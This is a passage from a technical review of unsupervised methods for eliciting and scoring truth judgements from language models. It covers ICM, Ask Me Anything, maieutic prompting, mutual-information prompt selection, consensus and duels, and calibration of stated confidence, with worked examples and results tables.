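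Useless labels can do well on either part of the score. If every label is False, each one is easy to predict from the rest. Without the consistency rule, the search almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label, though this rarely happened on TruthfulQA. Consistency alone rules out too little, because the rule for maths problems, that two different answers cannot both be true, is satisfied if every answer is labelled False.

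To test the labels, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on them and compared the results with those from training on other labels. The table gives the accuracy in percent. The reference labels came from the answer keys for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and from human annotators for Alpaca.

| Source of the training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 |
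| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |

They also had models guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80 percent accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators reached 60 percent.

The TruthfulQA figure is less impressive than it looks. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency rule for this dataset required two answers to a question to receive the same label if they had the same label in the answer key. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all count as wrong, so if a model recognises one obvious error, the rule lets it label the other three correctly too.

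Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the search with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled 256 examples. A user without correct answers would not have known when to stop. The search is also slow, because each step runs the model once for every statement already in the set.

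The two teams disagree about why ICM works. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part, but Shrivastava and colleagues got most of the benefit without optimising it directly. Two examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples, and bootstrapping with the consistency rule closed 83 to 100 percent. In the comments on a LessWrong post about ICM, *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, someone replicating the work also found that consistency mattered much more. The teams are partly describing the same effect in different terms, because bootstrapping picks labels that fit the existing ones and so tends to raise mutual predictability anyway.

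### Ask Me Anything: several questions, several votes

While examples leave the question itself unchanged, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) rewrote it in *Ask Me Anything*, because they suspected that "True or False?" was a poor way to ask. In a sample of the text used to train one family of models, ordinary questions were about 1,000 times as common as instructions to output True or False.

In their method, the model does the rewriting. One prompt shows examples of claims turned into questions and ends with the new claim. For the statement about Dante, the model might produce "Was Dante born in Florence?" or, with other examples, "Where was Dante born?" A second prompt has the model answer the question, and the system converts the answer into a vote. "Florence" counts for the statement and "Rome" against it. Some rewritings lose information. If the model answers "Who was born in Florence?"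 with "Machiavelli", the answer doesn't show whether Dante was born there too.

GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, scored 22.0 percent with a restrictive prompt on a test of whether a passage supports a statement. Contextual calibration, which divides the model's label probabilities by those it gives for an empty input, raised the score to 58.9 percent. Asking an ordinary question raised it to 83.3 percent, so the label prior explains only part of the low score.

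Each statement gets three to six votes from different pairs of prompts. A majority vote treats all prompts as equally good and their mistakes as independent, and Arora and colleagues found neither to be true. They used weak supervision, a technique that estimates how reliable each prompt is from how often the prompts agree. The simplest case needs three prompts that make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on true and false statements. Count a Yes as $+1$ and a No as $-1$, and let $a_i$ be twice the accuracy of prompt $i$ minus one. The average product of two votes is then $E_{ij}=a_ia_j$, and therefore

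$$a_1^2=\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}$$

Suppose the averages are $E_{12}=0.48$, $E_{13}=0.16$ and $E_{23}=0.12$. Then $a_1^2=0.64$, so $a_1=0.8$ and the first prompt is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 and 60 percent for the other two. Each vote is weighted by the logarithm of its odds of being right, so the weights are about 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. If the best prompt says Yes and the others say No, Yes wins by 2.20 to 1.80, although it would lose a majority vote. The full method also estimates which prompts tend to make the same mistakes.

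This weighting beat a majority vote by up to 8.7 points and never trailed it by more than 1.0. With the whole procedure, GPT-J outscored the published few-shot results of GPT-3, a model almost 30 times its size, on 15 of 20 tests. The gains were largest when the prompt contained the information needed for the answer. On Natural Questions, which tests recall of facts, accuracy rose from 13.7 to only 19.6 percent, against 29.9 for GPT-3, probably because the smaller model had never stored some of the facts it needed.

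### Maieutic prompting: explanations for both answers

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) has the model generate explanations for both possible answers. The name refers to Socrates' method of questioning people to expose their contradictions. The model first completes "Dante was born in Florence? True, because" and then the same prompt with "False, because". Each explanation is itself a statement, so the model can then classify it as true or false.

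An explanation passes a negation test if the model labels either the explanation or its negation true and the other false. If it passes, the system keeps the explanation and stops expanding that branch. Otherwise, the system prompts the model for reasons for and against the explanation, which produces a tree. The system drops branches that reach the maximum depth without passing the test.

The system then gives weights to two kinds of constraint. One weight measures how firmly the model accepts an explanation $E$ over its negation. The other measures how much better $E$ fits the answer $A$ it was written for than the opposite answer, where $Q$ is the statement that $E$ explains:

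$$w_E=\frac{p(\text{True}\mid E)-p(\text{True}\mid\neg E)}{p(\text{True}\mid E)+p(\text{True}\mid\neg E)},\qquad w_{E,Q,A}=\frac{p(E\mid Q,A)}{p(E\mid Q,A)+p(E\mid Q,\neg A)}$$

Suppose the model produces this tree, with invented weights, for the statement $Q$, "Dante was born in Florence":

- $A$, in favour of $Q$: "Dante was baptised in Florence."
- $B$, against $Q$: "Dante was a native of Ravenna."
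- $C$, in favour of $B$: "Dante is buried in Ravenna."
- $D$, against $B$: "Dante's family lived in Florence."

The model accepts both $B$ and its negation, so the tree continues below $B$. The other three explanations pass the test. The model gives True a probability of 0.9 for $A$ and 0.1 for its negation, so the weight for $A$ is $(0.9-0.1)/(0.9+0.1)=0.8$.

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| $A$ is true | 0.8 |
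| $C$ is true | 0.9 |
| $D$ is true | 0.7 |
| If $A$, then $Q$ | 0.7 |
| If $B$, then not $Q$ | 0.8 |
| If $C$, then $B$ | 0.6 |
| If $D$, then not $B$ | 0.7 |

The weights add up to 5.2, but the constraints cannot all hold, because $C$ would make $B$ true and $D$ would make it false. A MAX-SAT solver, a standard program for such problems, finds the assignment of truth values that satisfies the greatest total weight. Here it makes $Q$ true and $B$ false, for a total of 4.6. This violates only "If $C$, then $B$", the bad inference from Dante's grave to his birthplace. The best assignment with $Q$ false reaches 3.9, so the answer is True.

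Jung and colleagues tested the method with an early instruction-tuned GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false questions. They compared the method with asking the question directly and with taking a majority vote over 20 sampled explanations. The table gives the accuracy in percent on the development sets, which they also used to choose their settings.

| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
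| Direct question | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Vote over explanations | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

Part of the gain came from a separate model, trained on human-labelled data, which the best version used to judge which explanations supported or contradicted each other. With only GPT-3's own probabilities, as in the tree above, accuracy on Com2Sense was 65.6 percent. The depth of the tree also mattered. With a single level of explanations, accuracy was 61.3 percent, no better than voting.

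### Gains with newer models

Arora's and Jung's teams developed their methods for models that often answered incorrectly when asked a question directly, and further training has since removed much of that weakness. Training already seemed to reduce the benefit in 2022, when Ask Me Anything raised accuracy by about 11 points on average for three families of base models but by only 2.9 for T0, a model trained to follow zero-shot prompts. On some tests, T0 did better with question formats like those in its training than with the rewritten questions. Reasoning models also write out intermediate text without such a procedure, so the gains from 2022 are a poor guide to what these methods would add today.

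Examples still help some newer models, but unevenly. Krishna Kumar found that eight correct examples raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across eight classification datasets from 69.5 to 79.3 percent. Almost half of the total gain came from one dataset on recognising duplicate questions, where accuracy rose from 40.6 to 78.4 percent. Accuracy on film reviews rose by only one or two points, and on one set of paraphrases the examples lowered accuracy.

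With larger models, ICM has competed with human labels on a practical task. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. In the first version of the paper, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic reported a 60 percent win rate over the human-supervised assistant. The reward models show a similar pattern, since with 5,000 training pairs ICM was slightly better than human labels for Haiku and worse for Sonnet.

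When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels improved results by about 10 points, while most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing or collapsed. They suggest that large training runs on correct labels teach the model something new, which training on its own labels cannot do.

### From coherence to truth

All these methods except plain few-shot prompting rely on a similar argument. True statements never contradict each other, but false ones often contradict each other or something else the model has learned, so the most coherent set of answers should be close to the true one. This is a reason to reject contradictory answers, although a set of false answers can be just as coherent as a set of true ones.

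This is clearest in the calculation for Ask Me Anything. Only products of the $a_i$ enter the equations, so flipping all their signs leaves the equations unchanged. Prompts that are right 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time agree with each other exactly as often as ones that are right 10, 20 and 40 percent of the time. The method therefore has to assume that most prompts are better than chance, which is doubtful for questions on which the model repeats a popular error.

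Mutual predictability has a similar weakness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares it with a measure of coherence that predicts each label only from the labels before it, so that the probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole set. Suppose two statements must be either both true or both false, and the model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. As whole sets, they score $\log_2 0.9\approx-0.15$ and $\log_2 0.1\approx-3.32$. But once either label is known, the other is certain, so mutual predictability is zero for both sets and doesn't reflect the model's preference for the first. The paper shows that the two measures roughly agree when a set contains many statements that depend only weakly on each other, but related misconceptions don't meet that condition.

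In maieutic prompting, a false answer can even satisfy every constraint. Suppose the model consistently accepts that Dante was a native of Ravenna, with a weight of 0.9, and no explanation for the opposite answer passes the negation test. Only that claim and its implication, with a weight of 0.8, are left. Accepting the claim and making $Q$ false satisfies both constraints, for the maximum total weight of 1.7, even though the birthplace is wrong.

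Labels can also be consistent with each other but track something other than what the experimenter asked about. Wen and colleagues tested this by counting a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, while asking the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing indicated that preference to the model. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise with facts, because a widespread and consistent human error may be easier for the model to pick up than the truth.

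Canavan and colleagues tested some of these methods under less favourable conditions, including data in which a feature other than truth stood out. They also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value, and the methods scored both with about the same confidence. When the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, bootstrapped prompts ranked poorly if 99 percent of the training examples were safe. The researchers could measure these failures because they had the correct labels, but someone who uses such a method for lack of labels would see only confident, consistent answers.

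## Mutual information as a way to choose prompts without labels

Some wordings of a question work far better than others. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) wrote 20 templates for asking GPT-3 whether a film review was positive or negative. GPT-3 was right 94.4 percent of the time with the best template, which presents the review as part of a conversation, and 45.0 percent of the time with the worst.

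An experimenter with some correctly labelled reviews can try every template on them and keep the most accurate. Sorensen and colleagues proposed that experimenters without labels keep the template with the highest mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If an answer $y$ has probability $p(y)$, the entropy in bits is

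$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A Yes-or-No answer with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. At 90 percent Yes the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 100 percent it is zero. Mutual information is the amount by which entropy falls when one learns something else, here the input $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose someone has to guess a model's next answer before seeing the statement. If the model answers Yes to half of all statements and No to the rest, the guesser starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is 1 bit if reading the statement then makes the answer certain, and zero if reading it doesn't improve the guess at all.

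To estimate this for a template, the experimenter runs the template on $N$ inputs without labels. For each input $i$, they pool the spellings of each answer word and normalise, as for a truth score. This gives an answer distribution $q_i$, for example Yes 0.9 and No 0.1. The template's score is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

$$\hat I=H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\right)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(q_i)$$

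The first term is high when the model's predictions, averaged over inputs, do not favor one answer. The second is low when the model is confident about each input. A template therefore scores well if the model's answers are confident and vary between inputs. With two possible answers the score cannot exceed 1 bit, but with open-ended answers it can be much higher, so scores are comparable only between templates for the same task. The method differs from mutual predictability, which scores a set of labels instead of a template.

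### A worked example

The table gives the probability of Yes under six invented templates for two true statements, "Dante was born in Florence" and "Petrarch was born in Arezzo", and two false ones, "Dante was born in Rome" and "Petrarch was born in Venice". The Dante statement comes first in each pair. A probability above 0.5 counts as a Yes.

| Template | P(Yes), true statements | P(Yes), false statements | Score in bits | Right answers |
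|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 | 4 of 4 |
| Always Yes | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Inverted | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 of 4 |
| Yes for Dante | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 | 2 of 4 |
| Hesitant | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.12 | 4 of 4 |
| Leaning | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.14 | 2 of 4 |

For the accurate template, the average probability of Yes is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each individual answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is the difference, 0.53 bits. For the template that always gives Yes a probability of 0.9, the average is also 0.9, so both entropies are 0.47 bits and the score is zero. The method correctly rejects this template, even though its individual answers are just as confident.

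The inverted template gets every answer wrong and still scores 0.53. Swapping Yes and No everywhere changes neither entropy term, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which word each belongs to. The score also doesn't depend on what separates the Yes answers from the No answers. A template can answer Yes to two of the four statements in six ways, and at the same confidence all six score 0.53. One is right on all four statements, one is wrong on all four, and the other four are right on two, including the template that produces Yes whenever the statement is about Dante.

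The hesitant template is right every time but scores only 0.12, because the score rewards confidence as well as separation.

The share of true statements also affects the score. Suppose only one statement in ten is true, and a template gets all ten right at 90 percent confidence. The average probability of Yes is then 0.18, which has an entropy of 0.68 bits, and the score falls to about 0.21. A second template that answers with the same confidence but wrongly accepts four of the false statements would split its answers evenly and score 0.53. The method would choose the second template, even though it gets only six statements right.

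### How well the method chose templates

Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, including reading comprehension, missing words in stories, common-sense questions and film reviews. For each dataset they wrote 20 templates by hand and ran them on 500 inputs. They used eight models, from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to the largest GPT-3 with 175 billion.

On the largest model, the chosen template beat the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90 percent of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best template's. For the film reviews, the templates averaged 77.1 percent accuracy and the best reached 94.4 percent. The template with the highest mutual information reached 92.0 percent, closing 86 percent of the gap.

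The method helped little when no template worked. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest model's best template reached only 54 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, only the largest model had templates clearly better than chance. On the other datasets, the method chose an above-average template in 83 percent of cases across all models, and in every case for the two largest.

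COPA also shows how much can depend on a single template. With the largest model, the best template scored 0.044 and was right 78.2 percent of the time. The next highest-scoring template scored 0.036 but was right only 50.2 percent of the time. Another scored 0.034 and was right 76.2 percent of the time. Without the best template, the method would have picked one that was no better than guessing. As a precaution, Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the answers of the five highest-scoring templates. In all but one case, this did at least as well as combining all 20, with a quarter of the computation.

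Low scores can be misleading too. One film-review template scored 0.026 but was right 85.2 percent of the time. Its probabilities must have been even closer to 50-50 than the hesitant template's, while usually favoring the correct answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a template with a score of 0.022 was right 43.8 percent of the time and one with a score of 0.016 was right 68.0 percent of the time, so differences this small are a poor guide to which template is better.

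With only two unlabelled inputs, the method chose templates that were much better than average on the largest model. When only a few examples were available, it did better on average than using their labels to choose the most accurate template, because two or four labelled examples barely distinguish 20 templates. With more examples, choosing by accuracy was often better. A template chosen on one model usually worked on others. Of the 64 pairings of a model used to choose the template and a model used to answer, only one did worse than the average template.

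### The argument from calibration

Sorensen and colleagues give two reasons to expect the method to work. The first is that if GPT-3 is well calibrated, a template that makes it more confident should also make it more accurate. Earlier research had found that large networks are calibrated if training stops after about one pass through the data and become miscalibrated if it goes on much longer. Sorensen and colleagues calculated that GPT-3 saw its training data 1.57 times on average, so they expected it to be fairly well calibrated.

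If every template were calibrated, however, the first term of the formula would not help choose between them. When a model is calibrated on a set of statements, its average probability of Yes equals the share of statements that are true. That share is the same for every template, so the first term is too, and only the confidence term can differ. When some templates are miscalibrated, the first term guards against a constant bias towards one answer, but not against inverted answers or answers that depend on the wrong feature of the statement.

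Some templates are probably not calibrated. Models are trained to predict text, and good calibration on ordinary text does not guarantee good calibration on the words Yes and No after an unusual question. P(True), for instance, was poorly calibrated when models judged their own answers without examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues also argue that a model's entropy can be low because a label is common in the training text, rather than because the model understands the input. Mutual information discounts this confidence if it is the same for every input. But if a famous name in the statement makes Yes more likely, as in the Dante template, the score counts the resulting confidence in full.

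### The argument from data processing

The second reason is the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing data cannot add information about something else. Sorensen and colleagues apply it to the step from the raw input $X$ to the filled-in template $t(X)$:

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

They conclude that the template with the highest mutual information preserves the most information between $X$ and $Y$. But $Y$ in their estimator is the model's own answer, which changes with the template, so the templates share no upper bound on the right side of the inequality. The argument would be strong if $Y$ were the correct label, which is the same for every template. A filled-in template also normally contains the whole statement, so anyone with the prompt can recover the input, and the two sides are equal.

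The theorem does support a weaker conclusion. Let $Z$ be the correct label and $Y_t$ the answer under template $t$, drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. The model sees the statement but not the label, so its answer can carry information about the label only through the statement:

$$I(Z;Y_t)\le I(X;Y_t)$$

The score is an upper bound on how much information the sampled answers give about the truth. The accurate template reaches this bound, with 0.53 bits on both sides. The inverted template also reaches it, since someone who knew about the inversion could reverse every answer. For the Dante template, the left side is zero because Yes is equally common for true and false statements. When the score is near zero, single sampled answers are almost useless, though always taking the more probable answer can still work, as in the film-review case. When the score is high, the answers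 may still have nothing to do with truth.

A few statements with known answers can help settle this. If a template is right on all ten of ten such statements, it is very unlikely to be inverted or to be right only half the time, since a template with even odds on each would get nine or more right about 1 percent of the time. This check works only if the known statements resemble the unknown ones, because a model may handle poets' birthplaces well and drug interactions badly. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not necessarily mean high accuracy. They advise using the method only with some idea of how high mutual information must be on a given kind of task, which requires labelled data.

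### Rival scores as parts of mutual information

Several other groups have proposed ways to choose prompts using only a model's probabilities, each testing on its own datasets and models. Yang and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions, using the 13 datasets from their calibration tests with 100 prompts each. They ran ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters and mainly report results for OPT 2.7B, since the others gave similar results. They found that most of these methods' scores roughly match one part of the mutual information formula.

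| Score | What it chooses | Relation to mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Global entropy | The prompt whose final answers are most evenly spread | First term, with each answer counted as a whole vote |
| Local entropy | The prompt with the least confident answers | Second term, with the opposite preference |
| Minimum description length | For each input, the prompt with the most confident answer | Second term, applied to one input at a time |
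| Zero-label selection | The prompt that agrees most often with the combined answer of all prompts | Roughly the second term |
| Perplexity | The prompt whose filled-in text is most probable | Little in common |

Global and local entropy were first used for a slightly different purpose, in research on the order of examples in few-shot prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are under the model. Gonen and colleagues proposed choosing prompts with low perplexity, reasoning that a model should do better with familiar wording. But a familiar question need not produce a good answer, and perplexity doesn't take the answer into account.

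No method did best on every dataset. Global entropy and minimum description length did best when the labels were balanced, and mutual information did best when they were uneven. Prompts chosen by local entropy or perplexity were on average worse than a prompt picked at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that perplexity did worse than in earlier research by Gonen and colleagues because the earlier prompts always put the input first, while their own could place it anywhere.

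Yang and colleagues measured success by the F1 of the chosen prompt as a percentage of the best prompt's F1. F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives a label with the share of that label's cases it finds. They averaged F1 over the labels, so a prompt that always produces the most common answer scores badly. The best existing method, global entropy, reached 87.79 percent. This scale gives higher scores than the one Sorensen and colleagues used, which sets the average template at zero. On the film reviews in Sorensen's study, the average template already had 82 percent of the best template's accuracy.

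A combined method raised the figure to 94.98 percent. It counts each answer as a whole vote in the first term, chooses a prompt separately for each input, and uses all the tokens of an answer instead of only the first. However, choosing a prompt for each input was less stable when Yang and colleagues repeated the test with random halves of the prompts.

Calibration by marginalization, which divides each answer's probability by its average over all inputs, worked better still. With this correction, choosing prompts by mutual information computed from all tokens reached 96.85 percent of the best corrected prompt's F1. The experimenter has to correct both the scores used to choose a prompt and the final answers, since correcting only the scores made the results worse. The leaning template in the example suggests why. Its probabilities separate true from false statements, but at a threshold of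 0.5 it accepts all four. The correction changes its answers to the two false statements to No, which makes all four answers right, so choosing this template makes sense only if its answers are also corrected.

These results provide little evidence about sets in which true statements are rare, since Yang and colleagues left out strongly unbalanced datasets. Among the datasets with two fixed labels, the most uneven was split 60 to 40. The exclusion was sensible for comparing methods, because a method that had collapsed to one answer could score well on an unbalanced dataset by accident, but it also removed the cases where mutual information is most likely to fail. Mutual information favors evenly spread answers, so when only one statement in ten is true, it can penalize an accurate template, as in the example above.

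### Choosing by consensus

Liao and colleagues proposed zero-label selection, which treats the prompts' combined answer as the correct label and keeps the prompt that agrees with it most often. An inverted template can have high mutual information, but it rarely agrees with the other prompts, so consensus can reject it. Like the weighted votes in Ask Me Anything, this method works only when most of the prompts are right.

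*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable such a majority is. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, questions from 11 datasets, with each question worded in 4 to 15 ways. For 93.9 percent of the questions, more than half of the wordings produced the same answer, but the F1 of these majority answers was only 59.5 out of 100. On WiC, two randomly chosen wordings agreed 85 percent of the time, but the average F1 was only 11.5. This would happen if the model gave nearly every question the same label, whatever the wording.

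Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on the majority answers instead of using them to choose a prompt. On average, training raised F1 by 8.9 points and agreement between wordings by 11.6 points. On WiC, however, agreement rose from 85.0 to 87.0 percent while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0, a drop that no one could have detected without labels.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K2P*, replaced the majority with a stronger model, called the teacher. The teacher writes worked solutions, turns them into candidate prompts for a smaller model, and revises the prompts after seeing the smaller model's responses. The method then chooses the prompt whose answers agree most often with the teacher's on a separate set of questions. On four reasoning tasks with two small models, the chosen prompt beat the zero-shot prompt in seven of eight combinations. On average, it came within half a percentage point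 of a method that used correct labels.

The teacher need not be perfect. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher is wrong with a constant probability $\eta$ below one half, regardless of the smaller model's answer. Zhang and colleagues show that

$$\text{agreement}=\eta+(1-2\eta)\times\text{accuracy}$$

If the teacher is right 80 percent of the time, a prompt with 90 percent accuracy agrees with it on 74 percent of questions, and one with 70 percent accuracy agrees on 62 percent, so agreement ranks the two correctly. The formula fails if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. A prompt that reproduced all the teacher's answers would agree with it on every question but be only 80 percent accurate, while a perfect prompt would agree on only 80 percent of questions.

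Zhang and colleagues also show that the teacher's errors can distort a comparison between two prompts only on questions where the prompts give different answers. If every response contains a valid answer, the distortion is at most twice the share of questions where the prompts disagree and the teacher is wrong. When that share is 2 percent, a lead of more than 4 percentage points in agreement with the teacher guarantees a lead in accuracy, even if the teacher makes many other mistakes. Independent errors are more plausible with a separate teacher than with a majority vote over several wordings, because the answers in the vote all come from the same model.

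### Choosing by duels

An experimenter without reference answers can ask a model which of two prompts produced the better response. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) runs these comparisons, called duels, on unlabelled questions. If the two responses give different answers, the model picks the one it judges correct. If they give the same answer, it picks the one with the better reasoning. One prompt beats another by winning a majority of their duels, and the prompt that beats the most others is selected.

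Twenty prompts form 190 pairs, and each pair needs several duels because the judge makes mistakes. So the system keeps a running estimate of how likely each prompt is to beat every other, and uses its duels on strong prompts whose ranking is still uncertain. It occasionally adds a new variant of the current leader. Among methods that use no labels, this one had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks. On Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, it reached 94.2 percent, against 86.1 percent for the next best method.

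The method depends heavily on the judge. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct one 85 percent of the time on Web of Lies but only 59 percent of the time on a task about geometric shapes. On the shapes task, the prompt chosen by duels was 11.4 points less accurate than one chosen with labels. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the correct answer was picked 99 and 87 percent of the time, respectively. A judge that can pick the correct answer already has much of the knowledge the experimenter wants, so the method is weakest on questions that no available model can answer. Wu and colleagues also warn that the search may favour a style the judge tends to pick over correct answers.

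Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPA*, build a tree of prompts in which each new prompt is a revision of an earlier one. A judge compares each revision with its predecessor, seeing the two responses in both orders and rating its preference on a five-point scale. A revision can win its duel against a weak predecessor and still be a poor prompt, so the system doesn't simply keep the prompt with the most wins. It adds up the estimated improvements along each branch, lowers the total where the evidence is thin, and has the five best candidates all compete against each other. The Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a strength $\theta$ for each prompt:

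$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

The final choice is the prompt with the greatest strength. On five tests with GPT-4o-mini, Peng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 69.3 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for Wu and colleagues' method and 61.6 percent for the plain question. Choosing the prompt with the highest win rate against its predecessor gave 64.7 percent, and leaving out just the final tournament gave 68.3 percent. When Peng and colleagues used the same prompts with two stronger models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, their lead over Wu and colleagues' method shrank to 0.7 points on each.

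Neither team compared its method with mutual information, so these results don't show which approach chooses better prompts. Consensus and duels are easier to use with commercial systems and reasoning models because they need only text, while mutual information needs the model's answer probabilities, or many sampled answers to estimate them.

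## Asking the model for reasons, self-criticism and confidence

Besides asking for a verdict, a prompt can tell the model to reason before it answers, justify its answer afterwards, review it, or state how confident it is. These four kinds of reply depend on different text and can change different things, though people often read them all as evidence of what the model knows.

### What each request can change

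Text can influence only the tokens that come after it. Let $x$ be the question whether Dante was born in Florence, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the verdict. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the probability of a verdict is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Reasons that the model writes before its verdict can change the verdict, for better or worse, but reasons that it writes after answering Yes depend on that Yes and cannot change it. Asking the model to review its answer produces a second verdict, which depends on the first one and on how the request is worded. Stated confidence is also text that the model writes, unlike P(True), which the experimenter reads from the model's output probabilities.

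*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the timing of the confidence statement also matters. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly in six of ten runs. Before any reasoning, it should state 60 percent confidence every time. After reasoning, it should ideally state high confidence in the six correct runs and low confidence in the other four.

Reasoning improves verdicts mainly when the question takes several steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models with and without reasoning. When Google's Gemma 2 9B judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, reasoning raised its accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. When it looked for anachronisms in statements about history, reasoning raised its accuracy only from 87.4 to 87.8 percent, and the smallest model's accuracy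 fell from 77.6 to 67.2 percent.

The probability that a model assigns to "Yes" right after its reasoning is a poor truth score. By then the reasoning has usually stated an answer, which inflates the probability of repeating it, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Sampling several runs and counting their verdicts avoids this problem.

### Stated confidence

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models, including GPT-4, to answer questions on subjects from arithmetic to professional law and to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated confidence levels were between 80 and 100 percent, often multiples of 5, but the answers were right much less often than that. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence.

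They also asked models for several candidate answers with a probability for each. With another prompt, they asked for a confidence in every step of the reasoning and multiplied these together, so five steps at 95 percent gave 77 percent overall. Suitable prompts made the models less overconfident, but the stated confidences were still a poor guide to which answers were right.

Researchers use three measures to keep these two properties apart. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

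$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Unlike ECE, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation. It is the average of $(c-a)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

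Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested the stated confidence of 12 models using expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE ranged from 49 to 84 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but was below 6 percent for five of the six largest models on medical exam questions. GPT-4o answered 21.4 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly with an ECE of 70.5 percent, which implies an average confidence of about 92 percent if it was overconfident throughout. It answered 91.3 percent of the medical questions correctly, so its good calibration there may only mean that the questions were easy enough for its accuracy to match the confidence it usually states.

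The calibration of newer models also varies between tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when AI agents answered questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points when it told AI-generated portraits from real ones. Most of the models released slightly earlier were overconfident on that task, by up to 29 points.

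ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and stating 25 percent gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so this is not a ranking of calibration alone.

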